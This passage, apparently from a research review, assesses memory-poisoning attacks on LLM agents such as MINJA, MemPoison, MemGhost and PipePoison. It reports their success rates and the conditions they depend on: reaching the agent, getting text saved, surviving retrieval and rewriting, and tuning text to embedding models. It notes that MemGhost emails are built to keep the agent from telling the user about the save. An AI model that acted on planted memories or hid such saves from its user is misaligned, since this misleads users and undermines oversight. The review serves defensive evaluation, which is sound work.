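| Gemini, early 2025 | The user uploads a document | Generally no use of the memory tool while reading untrusted content | A notice after saving, with a link to the memories |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, February 2026 | The user clicks a link or shares a document | Filters for known attacks; separation of user instructions from outside content | A list of memories, which the user can delete or turn off |
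| Bedrock agent in Unit 42's test | The user submits a web address | None active; filters available | Nothing unusual in the reply |
| OpenClaw | The user asks, or a scheduled check runs | A general instruction to save what seems important | Text files on the computer |
| Hermes | The agent reads it during a task | A permissive instruction to save | Text files on the computer |

#### Reaching the agent

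Attacks on a chat assistant usually require the victim to do something, such as upload a file or click a button. An attacker can encourage this but can't count on it, and none of the success rates above account for the chance that the victim won't do it.

OpenClaw can be different because its users can schedule background tasks. An agent that checks the inbox every hour for urgent messages will read a stranger's email while the user is away. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attacker then needs only the user's email address. Anyone running such an agent should treat this condition as met unless a spam filter or a list of approved senders keeps the message out.

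#### Being saved

The strictest rule is that only words the user typed can authorise a save. Pulipaka and colleagues tried to enforce this through the system prompt. A short warning against saving from documents barely helped GPT-5.4, which still saved 96.8% of the false behaviour memories. A longer version they developed by automated search cut this to zero, and ordinary requests to remember something still worked.

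The longer prompt also held the other five models to about 6% or less. But when the researchers adapted the attack to defended prompts, the rate rose to 15.2% for GPT-5.5, 25.2% for DeepSeek and 64.6% for Kimi. A system prompt can't guarantee that the model will follow the rule, so software that disables the memory tool whenever outside content is in the conversation would be more reliable. Gemini had a protection of this general kind, but it failed because the outside text was still present when the user next replied.

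Even if perfectly enforced, a rule against saving outside content to memory wouldn't stop the links that Microsoft found, because their text arrives as the user's own message. The rule would also make an email assistant less useful, because a user who wants it to notice that a meeting has moved needs it to learn from other people's messages.

Filters that look for malicious instructions similarly miss many attacks that contain none. Torres and colleagues asked a GPT model to screen their attack emails, and it caught 85% of those that gave instructions but only 6% of those that politely stated false information. In MPBench, the same screening method with a different model caught 84% of the attacks containing instructions and 43% of the others. A false statement about a colleague's address looks like a true one, so only checking it against another source would reveal that it is false.

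#### Getting past the user

A notice that appears after a save, like Gemini's, lets an attentive user delete the memory. Rehberger recommended asking the user for confirmation before saving. GitHub's command-line Copilot has a permission prompt for new memories, but many agents have no such step. Dash and colleagues found that agents typically save what they decide to save without any check in between, and that Hermes can store a new procedure without approval.

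MemGhost depends on the user not noticing that the agent has saved something to memory. It trains its emails to keep the agent from mentioning the save, and Zhang and colleagues assume that users don't see the agent's tool calls or routinely read its memory files. A notice produced by the software would appear whatever the agent wrote in its reply. It would work less well for background tasks, where no one is watching and a request for confirmation would have to wait. It also wouldn't help much if the false memory looked reasonable, since a user who sees a new address for a client may simply approve it.

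An operator can check all three conditions by sending the agent one harmless email from an outside account. The email should contain a made-up fact that sounds worth remembering, and the agent should process it like any other mail. If the fact appears in the memory store without anyone having to approve it, anyone who can email the agent can probably save content to its memory too. If the fact doesn't appear, the test is much less conclusive, because an attacker can try different emails on a copy of the agent and send only the one that works.

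## Checking whether a planted record survives in a memory that is in use

A false record in the memory store helps an attacker only if the agent later retrieves it with its meaning intact. This is easiest when the store starts empty and keeps every text word for word. The memory of an agent in regular use already holds ordinary records when the attack begins, and the agent's software may filter or reword whatever it saves. Both the existing records and this processing can weaken an attack, but how much depends on the agent and on how the attack works.

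### Six ordinary records against MINJA

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated MINJA, the query-only attack by Dong and colleagues, on a medical-records agent. The attacker wanted the agent to return another patient's data when asked about one patient's last stay in intensive care. The researchers wrote 50 versions of the false explanation and sent two attack queries for each. They then asked the victim's question, and the agent retrieved up to three past records as examples.

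They ran this with an empty memory and again with six ordinary records in it. Four were general health questions, and two were about the same patient but on other matters. For the tests with five and ten retrieved records, they also raised the number of attack queries to four, which made little difference on its own.

| Ordinary records at the start | Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
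|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

The agent ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The victim's question names one patient, while the attack queries also name the other patient and explain the switch. Ordinary records about the same patient are therefore a closer match and fill some of the three retrieval slots. When the agent retrieves more records, it also retrieves malicious ones. In the ten-record test, the store probably held exactly ten records, six ordinary and four malicious, so the agent would have read all of them. The 38% would then show how GPT-4o-mini responds to a mixture of good and bad examples when the malicious records don't have to outrank ordinary ones to be retrieved.

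It is less clear why the attack failed on Llama. Sunil and colleagues report an injection rate of 99.95% for Llama and 26.67% for GPT-4o-mini with the six records in place, and they attribute the lower rate to the agent not retrieving the malicious records. But retrieval by edit distance doesn't depend on the language model, so the two rates can't both measure retrieval.

The study is also small, with one pair of patients and one question. Its version of the attack was weaker than the original, which uses 15 attack queries for each patient and shortens them until only an ordinary question remains. In the example Sunil and colleagues give, the shortened query still contains the false explanation and the second patient's number, so the stored question never becomes similar to the victim's. This could explain much of the drop. One of the two records about the victim also has an unfilled placeholder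 in its code, which makes it unlike the worked answers a real agent would collect.

The size of a memory store may matter less than whether its records are about the victim. Sunil and colleagues argue that a hospital system would hold millions of records, making the attack much harder still, but they didn't test this. In Dong and colleagues' main test on the MIMIC-III patient data, MINJA succeeded 57% of the time even though other users sent 50 ordinary queries, none of which mentioned the victim. The experiments differ, but this suggests that two records about the victim can hinder an attack more than 50 about other people.

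### Which ordinary records get in the way

Dong and colleagues also varied the number of ordinary queries, using three pairs of victim and target terms for each data set. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Data, and what the attacker targets | 25 queries | 50 queries | 75 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, a patient | 68.9% | 61.1% | 44.4% | 31.1% |
| eICU, a medication | 95.6% | 87.8% | 82.2% | 88.9% |
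| Webshop, a product | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.8% |

Dong and colleagues suggest that the attack weakened on MIMIC-III because its questions are short and have much the same structure for every patient. Two questions about patients' first recorded weights, for example, differ only in the patient number, which may barely change the embedding. Any ordinary question of that form therefore closely matches the victim's question, and its record can be retrieved instead of the malicious one. In eICU, by contrast, the attacker targets a medication, whose name and dose make up a good part of the question. In Webshop the target is a product, and a record of a search for shoes doesn't resemble a search for a toothbrush.

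The steady results for medications and products come from a test in which the ordinary queries never mentioned the victim's term, so the store held no ordinary records about the same medication or product. A real shopping assistant with many customers would have helped many of them buy toothbrushes. The test shows that MINJA can withstand unrelated records, which is much easier than withstanding related ones. Sunil and colleagues included related records, but used a weaker attack. Neither paper tests the full attack against correct records about the same victim, the result that would matter most to the operator of a busy agent.

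The attacker's share of the store was also large. Each of the 15 attack queries for a patient goes through four rounds of shortening, and the medical agent saves every run, so the attacker could have added about 60 records. Even with 100 ordinary queries, more than a third of the store would be malicious. An attacker would need far more queries to reach that share in a real hospital's system, and the operator would have more chances to notice them.

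Records from an earlier attack can also make a later one less likely to succeed. After the researchers planted records about one victim, the success rate of an attack on a different victim fell from 50% to 30% on MIMIC-III and from 86.7% to 70% on eICU.

### Fifty sessions of history in MemoryDojo

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how ordinary records affect five memory systems. The agents' tasks come from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack work. Each task is a separate session with a fresh context window, and only the memory and the state of the simulated applications carry over.

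For the test with a populated memory, the researchers built 31 sequences of 5 to 60 tasks. Before each sequence, they loaded the memory with 38 to 62 past conversations between a user and an assistant, about 500 messages on average. The agent read the malicious text once, in a tool's output during the first task. The attacker had one of four aims, such as getting the agent to transfer $10 or recommend a particular hotel. Testing every sequence with every aim gave 124 runs for each memory system, all using GPT-5.6 Luna as the language model.

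The five memory systems are A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora. Memora stores facts with links to the sessions they came from. When it retrieves a harmless fact, it can also retrieve the whole linked session, including any malicious text in it.

The table compares these runs with runs of the same task sequences that started from an empty memory. In each cell, the figure before the arrow is for the empty memory and the figure after it is for the populated one. A task counts as affected if the agent did what the attacker intended during that task.

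| Memory system | Later sessions that retrieved the text | Later tasks affected | Runs with at least one task affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% → 38.0% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% → 5.3% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% → 7.9% | 14.3% → 0% | 37.9% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% → 19.4% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% → 44.2% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60.5% → 45.2% |

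The history mainly reduced how often the systems retrieved the text and had almost no effect on whether they stored it. Once A-MEM or Memora had retrieved the text, the agent acted on it about 12% of the time, whether or not the memory had started empty.

Letta had the most affected tasks of the five products when memories started empty, but it was the only one with none when memories were already in use. A comparison using only empty memories would therefore have ranked it as the riskiest. Letta keeps a small block of core memory in context in every session, and the researchers suggest that existing memories influence what it puts in that block and how it summarises new material.

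The last two columns can give very different impressions of the same attack. With Memora and a populated memory, the agent did what the attacker wanted in about one in 19 later tasks, but it did so at least once in nearly half the runs. The share of runs is higher because a run had about 21 later tasks on average and needed only one success to count.

These results may still overstate how well planted text survives. The history contains general conversations about subjects such as which documentaries to watch, while the attacker's aims concern payments, messages and hotels, so few of the ordinary records would compete directly with the planted one, as in the MINJA test. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues also don't say whether they tuned the malicious text to each memory system for this test, which would have made it more effective.

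Another experiment came closer to testing a memory that already held related records, because the agent met the malicious text halfway through a series of similar tasks. With tuned text, planting it halfway rather than at the start reduced the share of later tasks affected from 46% to 7% for Letta, from 44% to 32% for A-MEM and from 30% to 23% for Memora. For Mem0, the share rose slightly, from 21% to 25%. Planting the text later also changed which tasks were left to measure, so small differences don't mean much, but Letta's drop is too large to dismiss.

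Ordinary use after the attack also displaces planted text. In the runs that began with an empty memory, the agent carried out the attacker's aim less often once more than 30 sessions had passed since the planting than it did in the first ten sessions. The exception was Letta, where the rate stayed at about 15%. But agents also make new copies of planted text. In a test on tasks of a single kind, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved malicious text retrieved at least one record that the system had written or altered after the original planting.

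#### Agents that load memory without searching

A planted record has to compete with other records for retrieval only if the agent searches its memory. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) covers agents built on a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and files. It reports no consistent fall in attack success as these agents answered more ordinary questions between the attack and the test. One possible reason is that some agents of this kind, such as Hermes, load their memory files at the start of every session, so a planted line competes only for space in the file.

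If an agent searches its memory, its operator can use a copy of the real store to test whether the agent retrieves a planted record when other records are present. The operator adds one harmless false record, asks the questions that users normally ask on that subject, and counts how often the agent retrieves the record. Subjects with many existing records should be tested separately from subjects with few, because an attacker can choose a subject that the store barely covers.

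### What rewriting does to planted text

Wang and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for assuming that memory stores text unchanged. Extraction can break these attacks, they write, because the LLM may drop a trigger that looks meaningless, save the trigger and the harmful content as separate records, or reword the trigger so that later queries no longer match it.

Wang and colleagues' own attack, MemPoison, uses a trigger that resembles a name, because LLMs tend to copy names exactly. It also puts the trigger and the harmful content in one sentence that makes sense only if both are present. They compared MemPoison with adapted versions of AgentPoison and MINJA on a personal, a medical and a financial agent. Each agent held 2,000 ordinary records, and the attacker normally planted one. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the three agents.

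| Memory system | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text stored unchanged | 43–72% | 6–45% | 92–99% |
| A-MEM | 6–31% | 11–26% | 89–90% |
| LangMem | 0–2% | 1–3% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 0–2% | 3–14% | 91–95% |

LangMem is a memory component for LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. Like Mem0, it rewrites conversations into short structured records. The older attacks almost never worked on either system, and MemPoison failed completely on Mem0 when the researchers removed the sentence linking the trigger to the harmful content.

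This is good evidence that attackers fail when they can only talk to the agent and rely on a clumsily attached trigger. It doesn't show that AgentPoison would fail for the attacker Chen and colleagues assume, who writes to the database and so bypasses extraction. MINJA was also at a disadvantage, because it normally plants many records in agents that save whole runs. For those agents, it is correct to assume that records are stored unchanged.

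Other experiments also found that rewriting weakens attacks. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues planted instructions through web pages and compared three ways of storing what the agent had read. The attack succeeded in about 77% of later tasks when the agent kept its raw history, about 12% when it saved written reflections, and between 3% and 15% when it saved refined lessons from experience. The researchers don't consider this a valid defense, because a harmful command that gets through even 15% of the time can become a lasting rule. That concern is fair for an agent that can run commands, but a drop from 77% to 15% still lowers the estimated risk considerably.

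Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in another paper called *MemPoison*. They ran 1,227 test cases on ten language models with three kinds of memory. Stores that kept whole passages were the most vulnerable, and those that broke text into facts were more robust. Without any defense, attacks still succeeded 62.6% of the time on average, so extracting facts doesn't make an agent safe.

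A false statement that reads like an ordinary fact loses less when rewritten than a trigger or a long chain of reasoning does. Once stored, it may also survive later changes to the memory. Wang and colleagues planted a record using the MemPoison attack, then ran up to 40 rounds of harmless conversation while the memory system merged, updated or forgot entries. The attack's success rate never fell below 90%.

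### When the model decides what to save

In most of their tests, Wang and colleagues used the language model only to answer questions, while a separate system wrote to memory. Their attack succeeded 88% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 in this setup. In Hermes, the same model both answers the user and decides what to write to memory. The table shows the results of their Hermes test, in which they presented a harmful medical recommendation as the user's preference.

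| Model running Hermes | Content stored | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-k2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 12% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that Claude's safety training works better when the model chooses what to store than when it answers from records it has already retrieved. Consistent with this, Claude stored the planted content in only a fifth of attempts, but the attack then succeeded in about 60% of those cases. An attack's success rate against a model with one memory design may therefore be a poor guide to how the model responds to the same attack with another design.

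However, the 12% doesn't show how resistant Claude is in general. A harmful medical recommendation is easier to recognise than a wrong supplier address, and the MemGhost emails succeeded far more often on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A model that judges records before they enter the store can reject harmless records or accept malicious ones. Sunil and colleagues built a filter that gives each candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1, based partly on a model's assessment. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, leaving the agent with no memory to use. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, each with a perfect score, and 54 of those were malicious. Any later check that relied on the same score would have accepted all 54 too.

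### Who puts the trigger in the victim's query

A computed trigger largely prevents ordinary records from outranking the planted one. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of ordinary records from 1,000 to 7,000, their single planted record still came first in more than 95% of searches that contained the trigger. But they and Chen and colleagues put the trigger in the test queries themselves, and in practice someone else has to include it. Dong and colleagues ruled out computed triggers for their own attack because an ordinary user can't change what other people type.

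One of Wang and colleagues' suggestions is to choose a trigger phrase that fits the victim's habits. This conflicts with how the trigger works, because the phrase has to be unusual enough that ordinary queries don't retrieve the record. The attacker could instead send the triggering query personally, but then the attacker would normally get the harmful answer.

An attacker could more plausibly hide the trigger in a document for the agent to summarise, but would then have to reach the victim twice, once to plant the record and once to activate it. The trigger also has to be in the text the agent uses to search its memory. In MemoryDojo, the system searches with the user's request before the agent opens any document, so a trigger inside a document would arrive too late. An agent that searches its memory again while working might include the trigger in its query.

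An attacker who can get a document in front of the agent at the right moment could put the harmful instruction in that document and skip the memory. Putting only the trigger phrase in the document might still help, because a meaningless phrase is less likely than an instruction to set off a filter. Wang and colleagues don't test this route in their main results, so their success rates of up to 95% don't account for the chance that the trigger never reaches the query.

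### Attacks that need no special phrase

Many attacks rely on something that the victim will supply without any help from the attacker.

| What the later session must contain | Who supplies it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A computed phrase | The attacker, by a second route to the victim | AgentPoison, MemPoison |
| A particular patient, medication or product | The victim, in the course of ordinary work | MINJA |
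| A subject or type of task | The victim | InjecMEM, MPBench, Trojan Hippo |
| Nothing in particular | Nobody | Zombie Agents, or text in a file that loads every time |

*InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack that needs only one interaction with the agent and takes effect when a later query touches the chosen topic. Gao, Xia and colleagues include records that take effect only on a natural occasion, such as when the agent prepares a month-end financial report. Without a defense, these changed the agent's behaviour in 76.7% of tests, compared with 45.4% for records that were openly harmful from the start. Each of those tests supplied the occasion, so the 76.7% doesn't account for the chance that it never comes up.

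A record planted without a trigger phrase has little effect on unrelated requests. When Wang and colleagues planted the harmful content with no trigger, the attack never succeeded on their test questions. In the MemoryDojo runs that began with an empty memory and mixed several kinds of task, A-MEM agents carried out the attacker's aim in 22.3% of later tasks of the kind the attack targeted and 3.5% of other tasks. The other four systems had a similar gap. Most of the gap arose after retrieval. A-MEM agents often retrieved the planted text during unrelated tasks too, but then acted on it only 5% of the time, compared with 27% in targeted tasks.

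The risk to a particular agent therefore depends on the victim's routine. An attack on invoices is a serious concern for an assistant that handles them every day, because the planted record is certain to become relevant. If the user pays only one invoice a year, the record may go unused until it is buried under newer ones.

#### Hundreds of copies in Zombie Agents

Torres and colleagues object that removing duplicates would stop the attack in *Zombie Agents*. Their objection concerns the searchable memory, where Yang, He and colleagues relied on about 240 stored copies to bring the planted instruction back during unrelated tasks.

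The retrieval results make the objection plausible. When the agent retrieved 50 records, about 23 of them were malicious. If every copy was equally likely to be retrieved, a single copy would have had roughly a 10% chance of being among the 50, and a smaller chance in a system that retrieves only five or ten. This estimate is crude, because a well-written copy might be retrieved more often than average, but it suggests that one accidental visit to the page would have much less effect than the experiment showed.

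Removing duplicates may be harder than Torres and colleagues suggest. Yang, He and colleagues wrap the same instruction in different sentences so that it matches different subjects, and a filter for identical text would miss these variants. A system that compares the meaning of records, or breaks them into facts before saving them, would be more likely to detect the shared instruction.

The objection doesn't apply to the paper's other test, which gave only three baited tasks to an agent that remembers just its recent history. The planted instruction was to visit the malicious page again before each action, so a fresh copy entered the history before the old one dropped out, and the instruction remained after more than 20 rounds. This attack works only if the page stays online and the agent keeps visiting it, so an operator who logs web traffic can look for the repeated requests.

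## Checking what the attacker needs to know about the agent

Researchers often tune the planted text to an agent before attacking it. This assumes the attacker knows one or more of four things: the agent's embedding model, its language model and memory software, the records already in its store, and what the victim will ask later.

A part of the agent, such as its model, can affect whether an attack succeeds even if knowing about that part barely helps the attacker. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved far fewer false memories than GPT-5.5, but this difference doesn't measure how much an attacker would gain by learning that a victim uses Claude. Measuring that gain requires attacking the same agent twice, once with text tuned to it and once with text tuned to something else. Several papers report only one of these attacks.

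### Where an outsider could find out

| Knowledge | How an outsider could get it | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | Default settings of open-source software, or a guess among popular models | A closed product, or a model that a company trained on its own text |
| Language model and memory software | Product names, documentation, source code, an account on the same product | A private company agent with its own prompt and memory tool |
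| Stored records | Asking an agent whose memory is shared, or finding an open database | A separate memory for each user |
| Future queries | The victim's job, the company's website, public collections of email | A user who asks about many unrelated subjects |

The embedding model is often easy to guess. Wang and colleagues argue that open models perform nearly as well as the best ones and are widely used in software such as Open WebUI, AnythingLLM and PrivateGPT. The attacker can't be certain, because an operator may have changed the software's default model. The attacker doesn't need to know the embedding model for an agent like Hermes, which copies its memory files into every session.

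Memory software is often equally open. Anyone can download Mem0, A-MEM or Letta and see how it handles a piece of text. Closed products are harder to inspect, but Pulipaka and colleagues built working imitations of ChatGPT and Claude. An attacker could also open an account on any of these products and practise there, though the company might notice. Only someone who works at a company could imitate or practise on its internal agent.

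The records in a personal memory are the hardest for an outsider to see, whereas any colleague can ask a team agent such as Claude Tag what it remembers.

### Tuning text to an embedding model

An attacker who has the same embedding model as the agent can check in advance how well a planted record would match later queries. The method that Torres and colleagues use is a simple example. They suggest sorting a public collection of emails, such as the Enron corpus, into topics and choosing the topic nearest to the request they expect from the victim. If $T$ is the set of texts on that topic and $E$ the embedding model, the score of an attack email $p$ is its average cosine with them:

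$$\text{Score}(p) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{q_i \in T}\cos\big(E(p), E(q_i)\big)$$

The attacker rewrites the email, keeps each version that scores higher, and stops when the score passes a threshold.

An attacker who uses a surrogate model can only estimate the score, but doesn't need the exact value. Suppose the surrogate scores the planted record at 0.80 and the best ordinary record at 0.70, while the victim's model scores them at 0.55 and 0.50. The planted record still ranks first. Even if the victim's model scored it at 0.48, it might drop only a place or two, and an agent that retrieves five records would still read it.

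Computed triggers depend more on the embedding model. Chen and colleagues search for a phrase that moves queries into an otherwise empty region of the vector space, using the model's weights to work out which word replacements would help. A company that sells access to a closed embedding model returns vectors but keeps the weights private, so an attacker would have to find the trigger on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one.

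### When the victim uses a different embedding model

Chen and colleagues computed triggers on five open embedding models, then tested each trigger on the other four and on OpenAI's closed text-embedding-ada-002. They report that the triggers transferred well on all three of their agents, including to the closed model. Transfer was better between models trained in a similar way. Two of the five were trained together with a language model, and the other three were trained by comparing matching and non-matching texts.

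Chen and colleagues suggest that if two models learned from similar data, a region that is empty in one is likely to be empty in the other. If so, a model that a company trained on its own private text should be harder to attack than a popular public one.

In a larger comparison of eight open models, Wang and colleagues found that their triggers worked for many combinations of surrogate and victim. The clearest exception was aMPNet, on which triggers computed with other models were less effective. To find out why, the researchers measured the similarity of 5,000 random pairs of texts under each model. Some models gave high scores even to unrelated texts, which means that their vectors lie in a narrow part of the space. Triggers tended to transfer better to those models than to models such as aMPNet, whose vectors are more spread out. This explanation is plausible, but eight models are too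 few to establish it.

Torres and colleagues used bge-small as the attacker's embedding model and MiniLM as the agents' throughout. All their success rates therefore include any loss from the mismatch, but they didn't measure that loss by running a comparison with the same model on both sides. The loss in retrieval must have been small with two of the four language models, because those agents retrieved the planted record about 94% of the time on average. Using the same embedding model could have raised that rate by at most about six percentage points.

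Dong and colleagues report that MINJA performed stably on the medical-records agent with six embedding models, including text-embedding-ada-002. They never tuned the attack to any embedding model, so this doesn't test whether an attack tuned to one model transfers to another. MINJA's final records contain ordinary questions about the victim's patient or product, and any competent embedding model places those near the victim's question. Adding random noise to the shopping agent's vectors reduced attack success only from 97.8% to 95.6%. An attacker who can write a record that resembles the victim's request in plain language has little need to know which embedding model the agent uses.

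Wang and colleagues warn that transfer may be worse for agents that combine vector search with keyword search, as OpenClaw's documentation describes. They didn't test this, and a computed trigger could transfer better or worse. Keyword search gives extra weight to rare words, so an unusual phrase in both the query and the planted record might match even better. For plain-language attacks, some evidence suggests that combined search offers little protection. In *MemoryDojo*, Mem0 and Memora both used combined search. When memory started empty, Mem0 retrieved tuned attack text in 72% of later sessions and Memora in 93%.

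### What practice on the memory system adds

Yang and colleagues also measured how much the attack improves when the attacker tunes the text to a known memory system. They gave a language model the attacker's aim, a general description of the victim's applications, and an account of how the memory system processes, stores and retrieves text. The model proposed versions of the attack text and tried them on invented tasks in a separate practice environment. After each round, it received feedback on whether the text had been lost during storage, missed by the search or ignored by the agent. The researchers then used the best version on the benchmark tasks, which the model had not been given.

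The table gives results for series of similar tasks that began with an empty memory. In each cell, the figure before the arrow is for untuned text and the one after is for tuned text. The last column counts only sessions that retrieved the text.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected | Later sessions that retrieved the text | Agent acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% → 44.0% | 89.8% → 93.4% | 23.4% → 47.1% |
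| Graphiti | 7.8% → 9.3% | 33.4% → 30.6% | 23.2% → 30.4% |
| Letta | 15.3% → 46.3% | 64.9% → 72.2% | 23.6% → 64.1% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% → 21.0% | 56.7% → 71.7% | 13.9% → 29.3% |
| Memora | 20.4% → 29.8% | 86.2% → 92.8% | 23.7% → 32.1% |

Most of the improvement came after retrieval. On A-MEM, the search returned the text in nine out of ten sessions even before tuning, and tuning roughly doubled how often the agent acted on it. On Graphiti, retrieval was the main obstacle, and tuning didn't remove it even though the attacker had a description of how the search worked. Detailed knowledge of a memory system therefore helps an attacker much more against some designs than others.

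The researchers used both the description and practice on a copy of the software to produce every tuned text, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. An attacker with the software but no description might do as well. The researchers also tuned the text to each memory system separately, so the figures don't show how much an attacker would lose by practising on the wrong one.

They did change the language model and used text tuned on GPT-5.6 Luna to attack agents running on three other models. Each new model also handled any memory processing that needed a language model. The table gives the share of later tasks affected.

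| Memory system | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0% | 24.0% | 28.9% | 33.9% |
| Graphiti | 9.3% | 0.3% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Letta | 46.3% | 4.9% | 35.3% | 15.1% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 2.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Memora | 29.8% | 48.7% | 38.8% | 31.7% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the tuning transfers. The attacks still worked on most combinations, but there are no results for untuned text on the other three models, so we can't tell how much of the benefit carried over. Retrieval failures don't explain Letta's low figures, since it returned the text in every later session with GLM-5.3-Flash and in 82% with GPT-5.4-mini. The tuning might have failed to transfer, or those models might be harder to influence with any text.

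### Practising on agents unlike the victim's

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how much an attack weakens when the attacker knows little about the agent. The attacker publishes content for agents to read and never sends the victim a query or sees a reply. The attacker practises only on local agents with a store of 1,000 records, generated from just the attack's aim and expected subject. The victim's store holds a different 1,000 records, including the correct answers to the test questions.

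Each practice run gives a score between 0 and 1 for storage ($w$), retrieval ($r$) and influence on the agent ($u$). The method, called PipePoison, then calculates a loss for each stage:

$$\ell_w = 1-w, \qquad \ell_r = w(1-r), \qquad \ell_u = wr(1-u)$$

The attacker next improves the stage with the largest loss. For example, if $w$ is 0.9 and $r$ is 0, the losses are 0.1, 0.9 and 0, so the attacker works on retrieval. Improving the text's influence on the agent wouldn't help while the agent never retrieves the text.

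Rewording malicious text to help one stage of an attack can hurt another. Zang and colleagues examined four earlier attacks on four memory systems and found that rewording the text for better retrieval reduced successful storage from 59.4% to 47.3%. The memory systems' own rewriting then reduced retrieval from 93.1% to 77.9%. Even an attacker who knows the exact embedding model can lose much of the benefit, because the victim's search compares the query with the rewritten record.

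When the practice agent had the same components as the victim agent, PipePoison succeeded in 73.4% of tests on average, compared with 54.3% for the best earlier attack. Agents that had read no attack text did what the attacker wanted in 0.35% of tests. The researchers then practised on three different agents at once and tried the resulting text on other agents. The table gives the ranges of attack success rates.

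| What varied between agents | Victim was one of the practice agents | Victim partly different | Victim fully different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework and memory software | 71–72% | 66–69% | 63–64% |
| Language model and embedding model | 71–74% | 67–71% | 73–74% |
| Both | 71–73% | 58–62% | 58–64% |

Using a language model and embedding model unfamiliar to the attacker did not consistently lower the attack's success rate. Unfamiliar software lowered it by 7 to 9 percentage points, and changing everything lowered it by 9 to 15. Even then, the victim retrieved the planted record in 86% to 88% of tests. The storage rate fell more, from 75–76% to 63–69%. The attacker also needed more practice, averaging about 28 rounds instead of fewer than five, but did all of it on their own computers.

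#### Why exact knowledge may be worth more

In a separate test, Zang and colleagues added the victim's exact configuration to the practice set, which raised success by only one to six percentage points. However, an attacker who knows the configuration has no reason to practise on anything else, and can practise for longer. When the researchers ran the method until the text reached a higher score, success against one familiar agent rose from 73% to 91%. Against three others it fell from 67–69% to 46–58%, because the text had become too specialised. Exact knowledge therefore adds something like 20 points for an attacker who makes full use of it.

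It could be worth even more, because those three agents were fairly similar to the ones the attacker had practised on. One combined components that had all appeared in the practice set, and in the other two only the memory software was new. All the frameworks and memory systems in the study are open-source products, many of them popular. A company's in-house system might differ much more from anything in the practice set.

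Success also depends on how the attacker practises. An attacker who gave all the practice agents and stages equal weight had a success rate of 41% to 45% on agents outside the practice set, compared with 61% to 64% when the victim's configuration was included in the set. When the attacker learned only whether each practice attack had worked, and not which stage had failed, success on the familiar agent dropped from 73% to 43%. A local copy of the memory software is therefore more useful than an account on a closed product, where the attacker may see little besides the replies.

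An outside attacker can't see some of the obstacles to an attack. In the main tests, the agent received the attack text as one of three results from a tool. With ten results, success fell to between 47% and 52%, and an attacker who publishes a web page can't control how many other pages the agent reads with it. The attacker also didn't know about any defenses. The most effective defense was a memory system that finds and resolves contradictions between records, which reduced success to 41–48%. The attacker had not adapted the text to this defense, and Pulipaka and colleagues found that adapting an attack could restore some of the success that a defense had removed.

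### Guessing the records and the queries

Chen and colleagues' method requires the cluster centres of ordinary records, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker can use a public dataset from another field instead of looking inside the victim's store. They computed their trigger using only LongMemEval, a collection of conversations with a personal assistant, and then attacked personal, medical and financial agents. On the three memory systems that rewrite or organise what they store, the planted record came first in 79% to 95% of searches on the medical and financial agents, compared with 90% to 98% on the personal agent. PipePoison's separate practice store supports the same conclusion for attacks without a trigger.

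An attacker who can't read the memory store won't know whether it already holds records that could interfere with the attack. Two existing records about the same patient may have been enough to weaken a simplified version of MINJA, and a true record that contradicts the planted one could help a defense detect it. The attacker can reduce this risk by choosing a subject that the victim probably hasn't discussed with the agent, such as a new supplier.

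Attackers find it harder to do without knowledge of future queries. In the *MemoryDojo* runs that mixed several kinds of task, planted text had much less effect on tasks the attacker hadn't targeted. Torres and colleagues saw a similar effect when they planted a standard prompt injection that they hadn't matched to any later request. The agents stored it about as often as the tuned emails, but it influenced a later session in at most 16.7% of tests. The standard injection also differed in style from the tuned emails, so the lack of a match may not fully explain its weaker influence.

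An attacker usually needs only a rough guess at what the agent will be asked. PipePoison's test questions shared only their subject with those used in practice. An accountant will ask about invoices and a recruiter about candidates, and an outsider can find someone's job on a professional networking site. An agent that performs the same scheduled task every morning is even more predictable. Insiders can guess more precisely, but Torres and colleagues' main results don't separate them from outsiders, so we don't know how much the extra detail helps.

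Attacks such as MINJA that need an exact term are more restricted. A product name is easy to guess, but normally only staff or someone who already has the patient's data would know a patient number.

### Which knowledge assumptions to question

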